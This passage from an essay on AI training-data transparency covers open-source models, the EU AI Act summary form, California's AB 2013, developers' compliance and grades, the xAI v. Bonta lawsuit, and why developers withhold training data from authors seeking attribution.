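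All of these experiments concern the later stages of training, where the datasets are small enough for researchers to retrain the model. A novel would normally be in the pretraining data. Retraining OLMo 3 from scratch without one book would be far more expensive, however much of the data is disclosed.

### Models with public training data

In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi are open-weight. Lambert's open-source examples are OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Hugging Face's SmolLM, and Marin. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because the company releases much but not all of the data.

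OLMo 3 has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a main pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and instructions, then another 50 or 100 billion that include long documents. Comma, another model that Barmina and colleagues studied, has 7 billion weights and trained only on openly licensed text. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a Swiss public consortium released its national model, Apertus, with its data and training code. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights. The European project OpenEuroLLM, which has a 9-billion-weight model called Prelude, also promises to publish its data.

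Some releases are meant mainly for research. In November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, along with the training checkpoints that methods such as TracIn need.

These models are small by current standards. The larger OLMo 3 has 32 billion weights, while an open-weight Llama that Meta released in 2024 has 405 billion, nearly 13 times as many. Developers of the leading closed models don't usually publish the models' sizes. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Lambert, who helped build OLMo, called the larger version the best open-source language model yet when it came out, but acknowledged that the OLMo 3 models "aren't huge".

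Open-weight models as a group are much closer to the best closed ones. In a September 2026 index of model capability cited by Mozilla, the top four models were closed and the next four were open-weight. Mozilla estimates that open models lag by about four months in the length of tasks they can complete. But none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An outsider can therefore download a model nearly as good as the leading chatbots, but will probably have to use a weaker one to get a complete candidate set. Findings from the weaker model may not transfer, since training examples can influence larger models in more abstract ways.

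### How common public training data is

The best figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Its records cover 851,000 models and run from June 2020 to August 2025. Paid annotators looked up further details, such as data sources, for 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads.

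The share of downloads that were of models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, people downloaded open-weight models without disclosed training data more often than truly open-source models for the first time.

These are shares of downloads, so a few popular models can change them a lot. Part of the decline may reflect a shift towards large generative models, whose developers disclose less, rather than a change of policy by particular developers. Before late 2022, about three-quarters of downloads were of models that classify text or images or convert them into numbers for searching, and the average model had only 217 million weights. The later figure is more relevant to someone who wants to trace a chatbot's answers.

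The 39% figure overstates disclosure among the models people talk to most. Hugging Face hosts models that anyone can download, so the figure leaves out Claude, GPT and others that companies offer only as a service. Developers of downloadable models often disclosed their training sets in 2022, but by 2025 models with disclosed training sets made up a minority of downloads on Hugging Face.

### Public datasets change

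A dataset can become incomplete after a model has trained on it. LAION, which developers used to train the Stable Diffusion image generators, consists of captions and the web addresses of pictures. According to Hugging Face, users have to retrieve the pictures themselves. They can't retrieve a picture if the website has since closed or deleted it, even though the model may have learned from it. Google originally released C4 as a program for rebuilding the dataset, and running it takes a lot of computing power. OLMo's developers avoid these problems by hosting the text itself.

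Some datasets lose files over time by design. The Stack, a large collection of computer code, lets programmers have their work removed and requires users to keep their copies up to date. A researcher who follows these rules will therefore lack some files that earlier models trained on. Those files can't receive attribution scores, so the remaining ones may rank higher than they should.

If the novelist has her book removed from a public dataset, future models that use the updated version won't train on it. But anyone who uses that version to trace existing models' answers won't find her book among the candidates, however much it influenced those answers. She could still score her own copy, provided the maintainers kept a record that the dataset once included the book.

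## What disclosure laws require and what developers have published

Few leading models have public training data. To support the premise that developers often disclose it, Zhang and colleagues also cite the European Union's AI Act, which they say asks developers to publish "detailed summaries of their training data", and two bills in the US Congress. A California disclosure law has since taken effect.

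The EU and California laws require developers to describe their training data but not to release it, so even full compliance would not give outsiders the examples they need to trace a model's outputs. A detailed enough description might still tell them where to find some of those examples.

### The EU form

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, including the models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must use the official form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which also explains how to complete it. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Developers of free and open-source models must publish one too.

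The form has three sections. The first identifies the developer and the model, gives the size of the training data and describes its content and languages. For text, the developer ticks one of three sizes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The third section covers how the developer respects copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining and how it removes illegal content.

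The second section, on data sources, matters most for attribution. The detail it requires varies by source:

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | The name of each, with a link |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
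| Websites the developer crawled | The crawler's name, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of the top 10% of domains |
| Data from users | Whether the developer used any, and which of its services collected it |
| Text or images generated by AI | Which models generated them |
| Anything else, such as scanned print or examples written by hired workers | A description |

Developers don't have to list individual works. The Commission reasons that the Act calls for only a summary, and that a list of works would go beyond one. If a developer licensed a novel from its publisher, the summary may reveal only that the developer licensed some text. If the developer bought a paper copy and scanned it, the summary may mention scanned books without giving titles.

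### Which datasets and websites get named

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text, that the developer used. A developer therefore never has to name more than 33 public text datasets.

Whether a dataset passes the threshold depends on what else the developer used. Suppose a public collection contains 200,000 books of about 130,000 tokens each, or 26 billion tokens in total. If the developer trained on 500 billion tokens of public text, the collection makes up 5.2% of that text, and the developer must name it in the summary. If the developer trained on 5 trillion tokens, the collection makes up 0.52%, and a general description is enough. A novelist is less likely to learn of the collection from a developer that used more public text, even though that developer's training data included the same books.

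The list of websites has a similar bias towards large sources. The developer ranks domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A site that hosts thousands of pirated books might make the list, but a novelist's own website probably wouldn't.

The list also covers only the sites that the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. Many developers get web pages from Common Crawl, a free archive that anyone can download. The Commission treats this archive as a public dataset, so a developer that uses it has to name the archive but not the websites in it.

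If a developer leaves a website off the list, the Commission recommends that the developer tell rights holders who ask whether it used protected content from that domain. This is the closest the EU rules come to letting outsiders check whether a particular work is in the training data. But developers can refuse, and an answer about a whole website might not show whether they used a particular book on it.

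### Dates, fines and supervision

Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to publish a summary by the time they release a model in the EU. Developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why they can't recover the information. Developers who continue training a model on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

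The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can require corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These serious penalties apply to the summary, not to the use of any particular book. The AI Office checks whether developers have filled in the form correctly but doesn't carry out a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data, so a novelist can't use this process to find out whether a developer trained on her novel.

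### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, came into force on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of generative AI. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) explains that they must post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
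- how many data points they contain, which developers can give as a range
- the types of data
- whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they contain personal information
- whether they contain aggregate information about consumers
- how the developer cleaned or changed the data
- when the data were collected
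- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The copyright question is more direct than anything on the EU form, but a developer can answer it with a single yes for the whole training set. A novelist can't learn from that answer whether her own book was included.

Shen and colleagues trace how the bill weakened in the legislature. Opponents argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets and harm competition. Legislators changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", allowed ranges in place of exact sizes, and narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative AI.

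Enforcement is also weaker than in the EU. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and doesn't provide for audits. Shen and colleagues expect California's attorney general to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

Private citizens can sue under the same law, but only if the developer's failure to disclose cost them money. A novelist would have to show that she lost money because of that failure, which is much harder than showing that she lost money because the developer used her book. Even if she won, the court could order the developer to comply or return money, but she couldn't collect a penalty. Shen and colleagues therefore think novelists and other creators would do better to sue over copyright.

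### Congress, the UK and Japan

Zhang and colleagues cite two bills, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 and the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024. Both lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the bills would have required companies to notify government bodies about their data sources. This would have given a novelist another description of the data, but not access to the text itself.

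In 2025, the UK's House of Lords tried several times to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they had used. The House of Commons rejected the amendments, and the final Act instead required the government to report on such disclosure. Japan issued a code on the subject in August 2026.

### How many developers have complied

For most of the first year, the leading developers published no summaries on the EU form. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that large developers were releasing new models with only brief descriptions of the training data, as in the documentation for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

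A month later, researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and a colleague from Mozilla searched for summaries and found four. They came from Hugging Face, the Swiss consortium behind Apertus, a Polish project called SpeakLeash, and Bria, a company that makes image models. The researchers also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, although Microsoft hadn't labelled it as the required summary. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Summaries from the leading developers were still missing in March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

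Many more summaries appeared around the time enforcement began. On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the lab had found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 by early December.

The threat of fines probably helped, since the duty hadn't changed. Later in August, the Commission contacted developers that hadn't published the form, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

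The number of missing summaries grew as well, from 20 to 46. The lab thus found summaries for 66% of the models it counted in August and 63% in December. These percentages are rough because the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and the 80 summaries it had found by December include several for old Microsoft models that weren't due until 2027. Still, the percentages suggest that developers have been publishing summaries only about as fast as they release models that need them.

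Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, Anthropic for six and OpenAI for four. OpenAI published a summary for the Luna version of GPT-5.6, but the lab couldn't find one for the Sol or Terra versions. As of August, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

Some of the summaries that seem to be missing may exist, because published ones are hard to find. The lab found OpenAI's through a general help page about the AI Act, separate from the company's model documentation, and found those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral partly by accident.

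### How the lab grades summaries

The lab gives each summary two letter grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain the method:

1. An evaluator checks up to 242 separate points. For example, the developer's name is one point and its contact details are another.
2. Each point scores 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient, and 0 if it is missing or too vague to use.
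3. The evaluator multiplies each score by a weight, so that important questions, such as those about data sources, count for more.
4. Scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness go towards the transparency grade. Scores for accessibility and comprehension go towards the usefulness grade.
5. The evaluator averages the scores, leaving out questions that don't apply to the model, and converts the percentages into letters.

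A second person then checks the results. In the first five assessments, the Swiss summary for Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 document scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about data sources by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

In August, most summaries got about a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness. By December, the lab had graded 64 of the 80 it had found:

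| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI got more than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. The summaries that got an A or A+ for transparency came from the Swiss consortium, Pleias, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha, all much smaller developers.

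A low grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law. The evaluators treat the form's optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who add detail, so a summary can lose marks for leaving out something the law doesn't require.

A high grade also doesn't mean that outsiders can get the data. Bria reported using only licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data. Its summary scored 95% for usefulness, although the form doesn't give readers any of the licensed images. The evaluators also couldn't compare the summaries with the actual training sets, so their "correctness" score can't show whether a developer left out a source.

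### What the largest developers have disclosed

OpenAI's summaries show that a completed form can reveal little. For GPT-5.5, the company had to describe the private datasets it got from third parties. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes them as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", which could apply to almost any data. It also names the company's web crawler, GPTBot. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5*, an evaluation of this summary, OpenAI lists only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't properly provide the required list of domains.

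OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its account of the types and quantities of data also applies to all later releases of the model. Anyone trying to explain a change between two versions would therefore have the same description for both.

OpenAI's disclosure under California law is similarly general. Shen and colleagues quote a passage listing publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Nearly any book could have entered the training data through at least one of these categories.

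Google published a single EU summary for what it calls the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family". The AI Accountability Lab objects that the models in this family differ significantly, so readers can't tell which data went into which model. For California, Google posted one brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Google acknowledges there that the datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material and that some contain personal information.

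Anthropic publishes a separate summary for each model, which Shen and colleagues prefer because separate summaries often show differences between related models. They also consider Anthropic's California document the most detailed of the three they describe, with some information about how the company acquired and processed its data. But they criticise phrases such as "some data was collected up to" a certain date, which don't give dates for the rest of the data. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped users' comments to train Claude. Shen and colleagues found no information in Anthropic's summary about which domains the company had scraped, so the summary doesn't help anyone check Reddit's claim.

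xAI has published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and for a voice model, while it challenges California's law in court. The lab found that xAI's summary for Grok listed no measures in the section about removing illegal content.

The Grok 4.5 summary also shows how little the size categories reveal. Maynard, who compiles a dataset of these summaries, compared eleven of them. Six were in the category for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and five were in the category for 1 billion to 10 trillion. Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were in the same category as an open model with only 3 billion weights. The middle category isn't much more precise, since its upper limit is 10,000 times its lower limit.

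As of August, no developer had met the requirement to list the websites it crawled, according to the lab. Most developers said they used Common Crawl but not which edition. The archive comes out in dated editions, so a novelist who knew the edition would know which pages to search. Otherwise, she would have to search many editions and still not know which of them the developer had used.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a Stanford scorecard of what AI developers disclose. Orr reports that its December 2025 edition ranked the composition of training data among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, with particularly little information on how developers acquire data and what the data are like. That edition came out before most leading developers had published their EU summaries, but the summaries published since then have added little of this information.

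### What the summaries are good for

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summaries are meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The summaries can do this without supporting attribution. If a summary names a public collection of books, a novelist can search it for her own books. If it lists a website that hosts pirated copies, she has a reason to ask the developer for more information. If it names the developer's crawler, she can request that it not visit her website in future, though this works only if the developer respects such requests.

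These benefits depend on specific answers. The AI Accountability Lab found that some developers, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, so website owners don't know which ones to block.

A standard form also makes it easier to compare developers and to notice when they leave something out. Maynard found the size categories of little use for this, but developers' answers to the questions about sources differed meaningfully. Shen and colleagues likewise recommend a standard format, which California doesn't have. They think the main readers should be journalists, researchers and non-profits, who can interpret the disclosures for everyone else. The lab's grades are an example of such interpretation.

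In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future welcomes the Commission's decision to make the form cover every stage of training, as Open Future had proposed. It had also proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, but the Commission settled for broad ranges. A novelist could have learned from precise figures how much of the training data consisted of books, though not which books.

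### Whether enforcement can make summaries accurate

Shen and colleagues distinguish between making developers publish a disclosure and making sure it is accurate. The EU can make developers publish, but checking accuracy is harder because officials would need to understand how developers build training sets, and few people in government agencies do.

False or incomplete summaries of training data could be much harder to catch than false food labels. Anyone with a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a box of cereal, but an outsider can't count the novels in a private training set. Even with food, when the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products in 1994, 48% had labels that misstated how much vitamin A or C they contained. The agency later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

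Developers also have a reason to reveal as little as possible. A developer that admits to using a pirated collection may face a copyright suit costing far more than California's $2,500 penalties. Withholding information is riskier in the EU, where the maximum fine is much larger. But a developer may still consider a vague summary safer than a precise one if it expects regulators to accept both.

Companies can also avoid saying anything useful by disclosing too much. When American law began to require labels for sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting. Similarly, a statement that a training set "may include" copyrighted material is hard to disprove, and it gives a novelist no reason to think her book is more likely to be in the data than anyone else's.

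Orr argues that even a complete list of contents wouldn't explain why the developer included one source and left out another, or how anyone could challenge that choice. Disclosures also leave out how crawlers select pages, and research on crawling shows that this selection can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. Developers usually write their documentation after building the dataset, in a tidy account that hides the improvised decisions they made.

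This argument is strong when the goal is to hold companies accountable. Attribution depends first on the contents of the data, whatever the developer's reasons for choosing them. But if influence scores showed that pirated novels had shaped a chatbot's answers, a novelist would probably want to know who had decided to use them and why. The scores don't include that information, so Orr's proposals would complement access to the data, not replace it.

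### What a complete summary supplies for attribution

Suppose a developer fills in every compulsory part of the EU form honestly and precisely. An outsider who wants to trace one of the model's outputs would then have the following:

| What attribution needs | What the summary supplies |
|---|---|
| The text of every training example | Links to the large public datasets where they exist, but no text from licensed or other private data |
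| Proof that a particular document was in the training set | None, unless the developer used all of a named public dataset that contains it |
| The number of examples | One of three broad size ranges for each type of data |
| A random sample of the training set, to estimate the Hessian | None, though public datasets could provide a rough substitute |
| The same mixture of data, to train a proxy model | The main types of source, without their proportions |
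| The model's weights, or enough detail to build a similar model | Neither |

The links are the most valuable part because they can lead to actual text. But a developer rarely trains on everything in a public dataset. It usually removes duplicates and low-quality pages first, and the form requires only a general explanation of how the developer chose what to keep. An outsider who downloads the dataset would therefore have many texts that the model wasn't trained on, and couldn't use influence scores to identify them.

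The summary is most useful when all the training data is public, as it is for Apertus, but the AI Act did not require the Swiss consortium that developed Apertus to release that data.

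## Why developers withhold training data

The Swiss consortium released the data for Apertus, and the Allen Institute released the data for OLMo, but most developers withhold theirs. They want to protect trade secrets and avoid lawsuits, they worry about exposing personal or illegal material, and they object to the work a release would involve.

Each of these reasons may justify refusing some requests but not others. A novelist, for example, could ask a developer to summarize its training data, to say whether the data includes her book, or to share the data itself.

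### What a list of sources tells a rival

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has argued the case for trade secrets in court. On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the law. Its complaint described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

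xAI explained its objection to disclosure in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. It argued that developers spend heavily on finding good data that their competitors lack. For example, many developers might train a model on legal material from federal and state court websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a legal information site, or the Government Publishing Office. A rival that saw those names on a list could immediately collect the same material.

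A developer's list of training sources can be valuable even if every source on it is public, because finding out which sources help takes work. Suppose a developer tests 200 sources and finds that ten of them make its model better at legal questions. A rival that sees the names of those ten can skip testing the other 190.

xAI makes similar claims about the size of its datasets, which would show rivals how much they lack, and about its cleaning methods, which would show them what data it considers useful. It adds that consumers judge a model by how well it performs, so competitors would benefit most from the disclosures.

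This is a strong argument against publishing a detailed list of sources, and an even stronger one against releasing the data, since rivals could download the results of all that collecting and cleaning without doing the work themselves. It is much weaker against a general summary. xAI posted one for California the day after it sued, and says the summary reveals no trade secrets. xAI also cites court orders that protect AI training data in other lawsuits, but a general description of the data isn't a secret just because the data need to be kept confidential.

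OpenAI and Anthropic posted training data summaries without suing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that if the attorney general accepts those summaries, xAI will probably have to show why complying would burden it more than it burdens its competitors.

In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This objection doesn't settle the legal question, because courts have accepted that a new combination of public information can be a trade secret. It is more persuasive when someone asks about a single work, such as a novelist asking about her own novel, because she isn't requesting xAI's combination of sources and the novel isn't xAI's secret.

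One yes or no about one book would tell a rival almost nothing, but a large number of answers could reveal the list of sources. Suppose a developer used 30% of the pages on a website, and a rival asks about ten of its pages chosen at random. The chance that all ten answers are "no" is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

so ten questions would expose the site about 97% of the time. With 100,000 questions, the rival could check 10,000 sites. The developer could prevent most of this by answering only people who show that they own the work in question.

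### xAI v. Bonta

xAI's lawsuit makes three constitutional claims. One relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, and xAI argues that forcing it to publish its secrets would destroy them. It also began developing its models in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill. Sokhansanj thinks that the law's coverage of models released since January 2022 could help this claim, because courts ask whether a company could reasonably have expected to keep its information confidential.

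xAI's other claims are that California violates its right to free speech by making it publish facts it would rather withhold, and that the law is too vague. The law doesn't define "dataset" or make clear whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages, xAI argues.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to suspend enforcement of California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes his reasoning. On the property claim, he found that xAI had written about the industry in general instead of its own data. xAI admitted that many companies' datasets overlap, and it didn't allege that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but a company has to identify its secret precisely enough to distinguish it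 from what others in the field already know. Courts can let companies file such details under seal, so identifying the secret needn't make it public.

The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. Laws that make a company speak directly to the public usually have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. For commercial speech, the government only has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and he didn't believe they would be useless to consumers. But he had too little evidence to decide whether the law went further than necessary.

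He found the vagueness claim weaker, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. Overall, he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). An injunction requires a likelihood of prevailing, so the decision left the law in force without settling whether it is constitutional.

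xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state's lawyers answered that a general description is enough to comply and that xAI had not named any particular secret the law would expose, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

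Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting California, compares the training data summary to the list of ingredients on a food label. The comparison is reasonable for the summaries developers have published so far, which don't show competitors how to reproduce a model but also don't let anyone trace an output to particular training examples.

The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. It is considering only whether to protect xAI from enforcement while the case continues. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the district court has paused its proceedings in the meantime.

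California's answer about trade secrets is convincing as long as the summary AB 2013 requires stays general. If the state demanded the name of every source, xAI could easily identify a trade secret it would have to reveal. Laws like AB 2013 therefore lend little support to Zhang and colleagues' premise about disclosure, because California defends its law by arguing that developers can comply without revealing much.

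Even if California wins, the ruling wouldn't establish that a state can make developers answer questions about individual books or release their data. Legal experts fear that a win for xAI on free speech grounds would endanger other AI transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, and Sokhansanj notes that the same reasoning could threaten financial, environmental and health disclosures.

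Legislators can reduce the conflict between disclosure requirements and trade secrets by letting companies remove the secrets from what they publish, as California does in its AI law SB 53. But developers would probably remove the names of sources first from a summary of training data.

### Evidence for copyright lawsuits

To win a copyright case, a novelist has to show that the developer copied her book. Membership inference is weak evidence of that, but the developer's confirmation that it trained on the book would be very strong evidence. Releasing the training data would give the same evidence to every author whose work is in it. A general summary of the data is less risky for the developer, unless it names a pirated collection.

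A developer may find it cheaper to break a disclosure rule than to obey it. The US Copyright Act normally allows damages of at least $750 for each infringed work if the owner registered it in time, or at least $75 million for 100,000 books. If disclosure raises the developer's chance of losing a lawsuit over those books by p, it adds at least p × $75 million to the developer's expected damages. The developer saves money by staying silent whenever the added damages are more than the penalty for breaking the rule.

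| Penalty for staying silent | Silence is cheaper if disclosure raises the chance of losing by more than |
|---|---|
| $2,500, the most California can charge for one violation | 0.0033 percentage points |
| $2.5 million, for 1,000 such violations | 3.3 percentage points |
| $15 million, close to the fixed amount in the EU's rules | 20 percentage points |

These figures assume that the regulator always imposes the penalty. If it often doesn't, not disclosing costs the developer even less. But the developer would owe nothing for training on the books if courts decided that this was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission.

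Even a developer that is confident of this defence has a reason to withhold its training data, because it has to pay lawyers in every case. Telling 100,000 authors that it used their books could prompt many lawsuits before the courts have settled the question. The risk of lawsuits is a weak reason for the law to allow secrecy, because if the copying was unlawful, secrecy prevents authors from claiming money they are entitled to. A blanket licence would remove much of the conflict, since authors could then receive payment without suing.

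Authors who sue can ask the court to order disclosure, so secrecy mostly protects developers from authors who lack the money or evidence to start a case. Even authors who sue may not learn everything. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California doubted Meta's account of the magazines it had used for training. Meta had identified only nine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge called the idea that it had used no others "rather fanciful".

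### Personal and illegal material

Text collected from the web includes home addresses, forum posts about illnesses, pirated books and some material that is illegal to possess. A developer that published its training set would give everyone a new copy of all this, including pages that their owners have since deleted. A novelist who wants to know what her book contributed to a chatbot might not welcome a full release either, because it would give the book away for free. If the developer licensed the book from her publisher, the contract may well forbid republication.

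Developers can filter out harmful documents first, but filters miss some. If a filter missed one harmful document for every ten million it scanned, 320 would remain among OLMo's 3.2 billion documents.

Developers who publish a dataset risk others finding illegal material in it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset of nearly six billion captions and links to images, contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the organisation that maintained the dataset, took it offline and in August 2024 published a new version without 2,236 of the links. Removing them was right, but anyone who uses the new version to trace an older model's outputs will be missing those images.

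The same episode also supports disclosure. Thiel could examine the links because LAION had published them, whereas outsiders couldn't have checked a company's private collection. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites Thiel's report in its brief for California. Another brief, quoted in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), argues more generally that undisclosed data "can conceal personal information" and illegal material.

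Privacy is no reason to refuse a summary of the training data, because a summary republishes none of the text. Answering questions about whether individual documents are in the data is a little riskier. The person asking usually has the text already, but if the service accepts short phrases, people could use it to confirm guesses. For example, someone could submit a person's name and phone number with all 10,000 possibilities for the last four digits and see which one the service confirms. The developer could prevent this by accepting only long passages. For specialised datasets, such as the hospital records that Shokri and colleagues studied, even an honest question about a whole document can be a privacy problem.

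A detailed summary of training data can create a security risk, because someone who knows which websites a developer uses could plant text on them to influence its next model. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) discuss secrecy as a security measure in general. They accept that hiding how a system works can make an attacker's job harder, but they warn against relying on it because the weaknesses remain and fewer people can find them. If developers withheld their sources, for example, an attacker could still guess that most of them use Wikipedia, while outside researchers couldn't inspect the training sets for planted text.

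Computer security researchers compromise in such cases by reporting a flaw privately, giving the company time to fix it, and then publishing. This doesn't require anyone to reveal everything about a system, and Hall and colleagues don't argue that anyone should.

### The work of disclosure and AB 412

xAI also objects to the work that California's summary requires. It says that it would have to find, catalogue and summarise information about the data for every model since 2022, at a cost that rises with the age of the model. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the institute's brief to the appeals court, finds no sign of an undue burden on xAI's speech. The practical burden doesn't look heavy for new models either. xAI has completed the EU's longer form for Grok 4.5, and some of the best summaries on that form came from developers with far less money. Its complaint is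 more reasonable for old models, if nobody kept good records.

The objection to another California bill, AB 412, is much stronger. The bill would require developers to track and disclose every registered copyrighted work they use in training. In *California's A.B. 412*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2025) calls this requirement "an impossible standard" that could crush startups and entrench the largest technology companies. The state Assembly passed the bill in 2025, and the Senate carried it over into 2026.

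The standard would be hard to meet. Copyright registrations identify a novel by details such as its title and author, but a web page that quotes three paragraphs of it may give neither. The full novel might also appear in dozens of files, some with the wrong title. A developer would have to match billions of documents against millions of registrations, usually without a searchable copy of the registered work, though a large company could at least pay people to try.

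This objection hardly affects membership access, because the novelist supplies the text. The developer needs to index its training data only once and can then search it for any book. Barmina and colleagues needed up to 70,000 processor-hours to index OLMo 3's pretraining data. At an assumed five cents per processor-hour, that would cost up to $3,500, and indexing a training set ten times larger would cost around $35,000. Storage and staff would add to this, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. A law that made developers answer questions from copyright owners would therefore give authors much of what AB 412 promises, without requiring anyone to identify every work in advance.

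Releasing the data would be even easier than identifying the works it contains. At about four bytes per token, the 4.6 trillion tokens that Liu and colleagues searched come to roughly 18 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive.

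## Access to training data without publication

Most of the developers' reasons for withholding training data are objections to publishing it, and they are weaker if a court, regulator or auditor examines the data in private, or if the developer searches it on someone's behalf. Cryptographers have also worked on ways to check claims about data without showing it to outsiders.

| Arrangement | Who sees the data | What it can establish | Whom a novelist has to trust | Use so far |
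|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court inspection | Experts and lawyers for the people suing | Whether particular works are in the data | The developer, to show everything it has | OpenAI's training data, from 2024 |
| Regulator's request | Officials, if they ask for the data | Whether the developer follows the rules | The officials and the developer's answers | EU requests in August 2026 |
| Attribution by the developer | Nobody new | Influence scores | The developer | Research, and one music licence |
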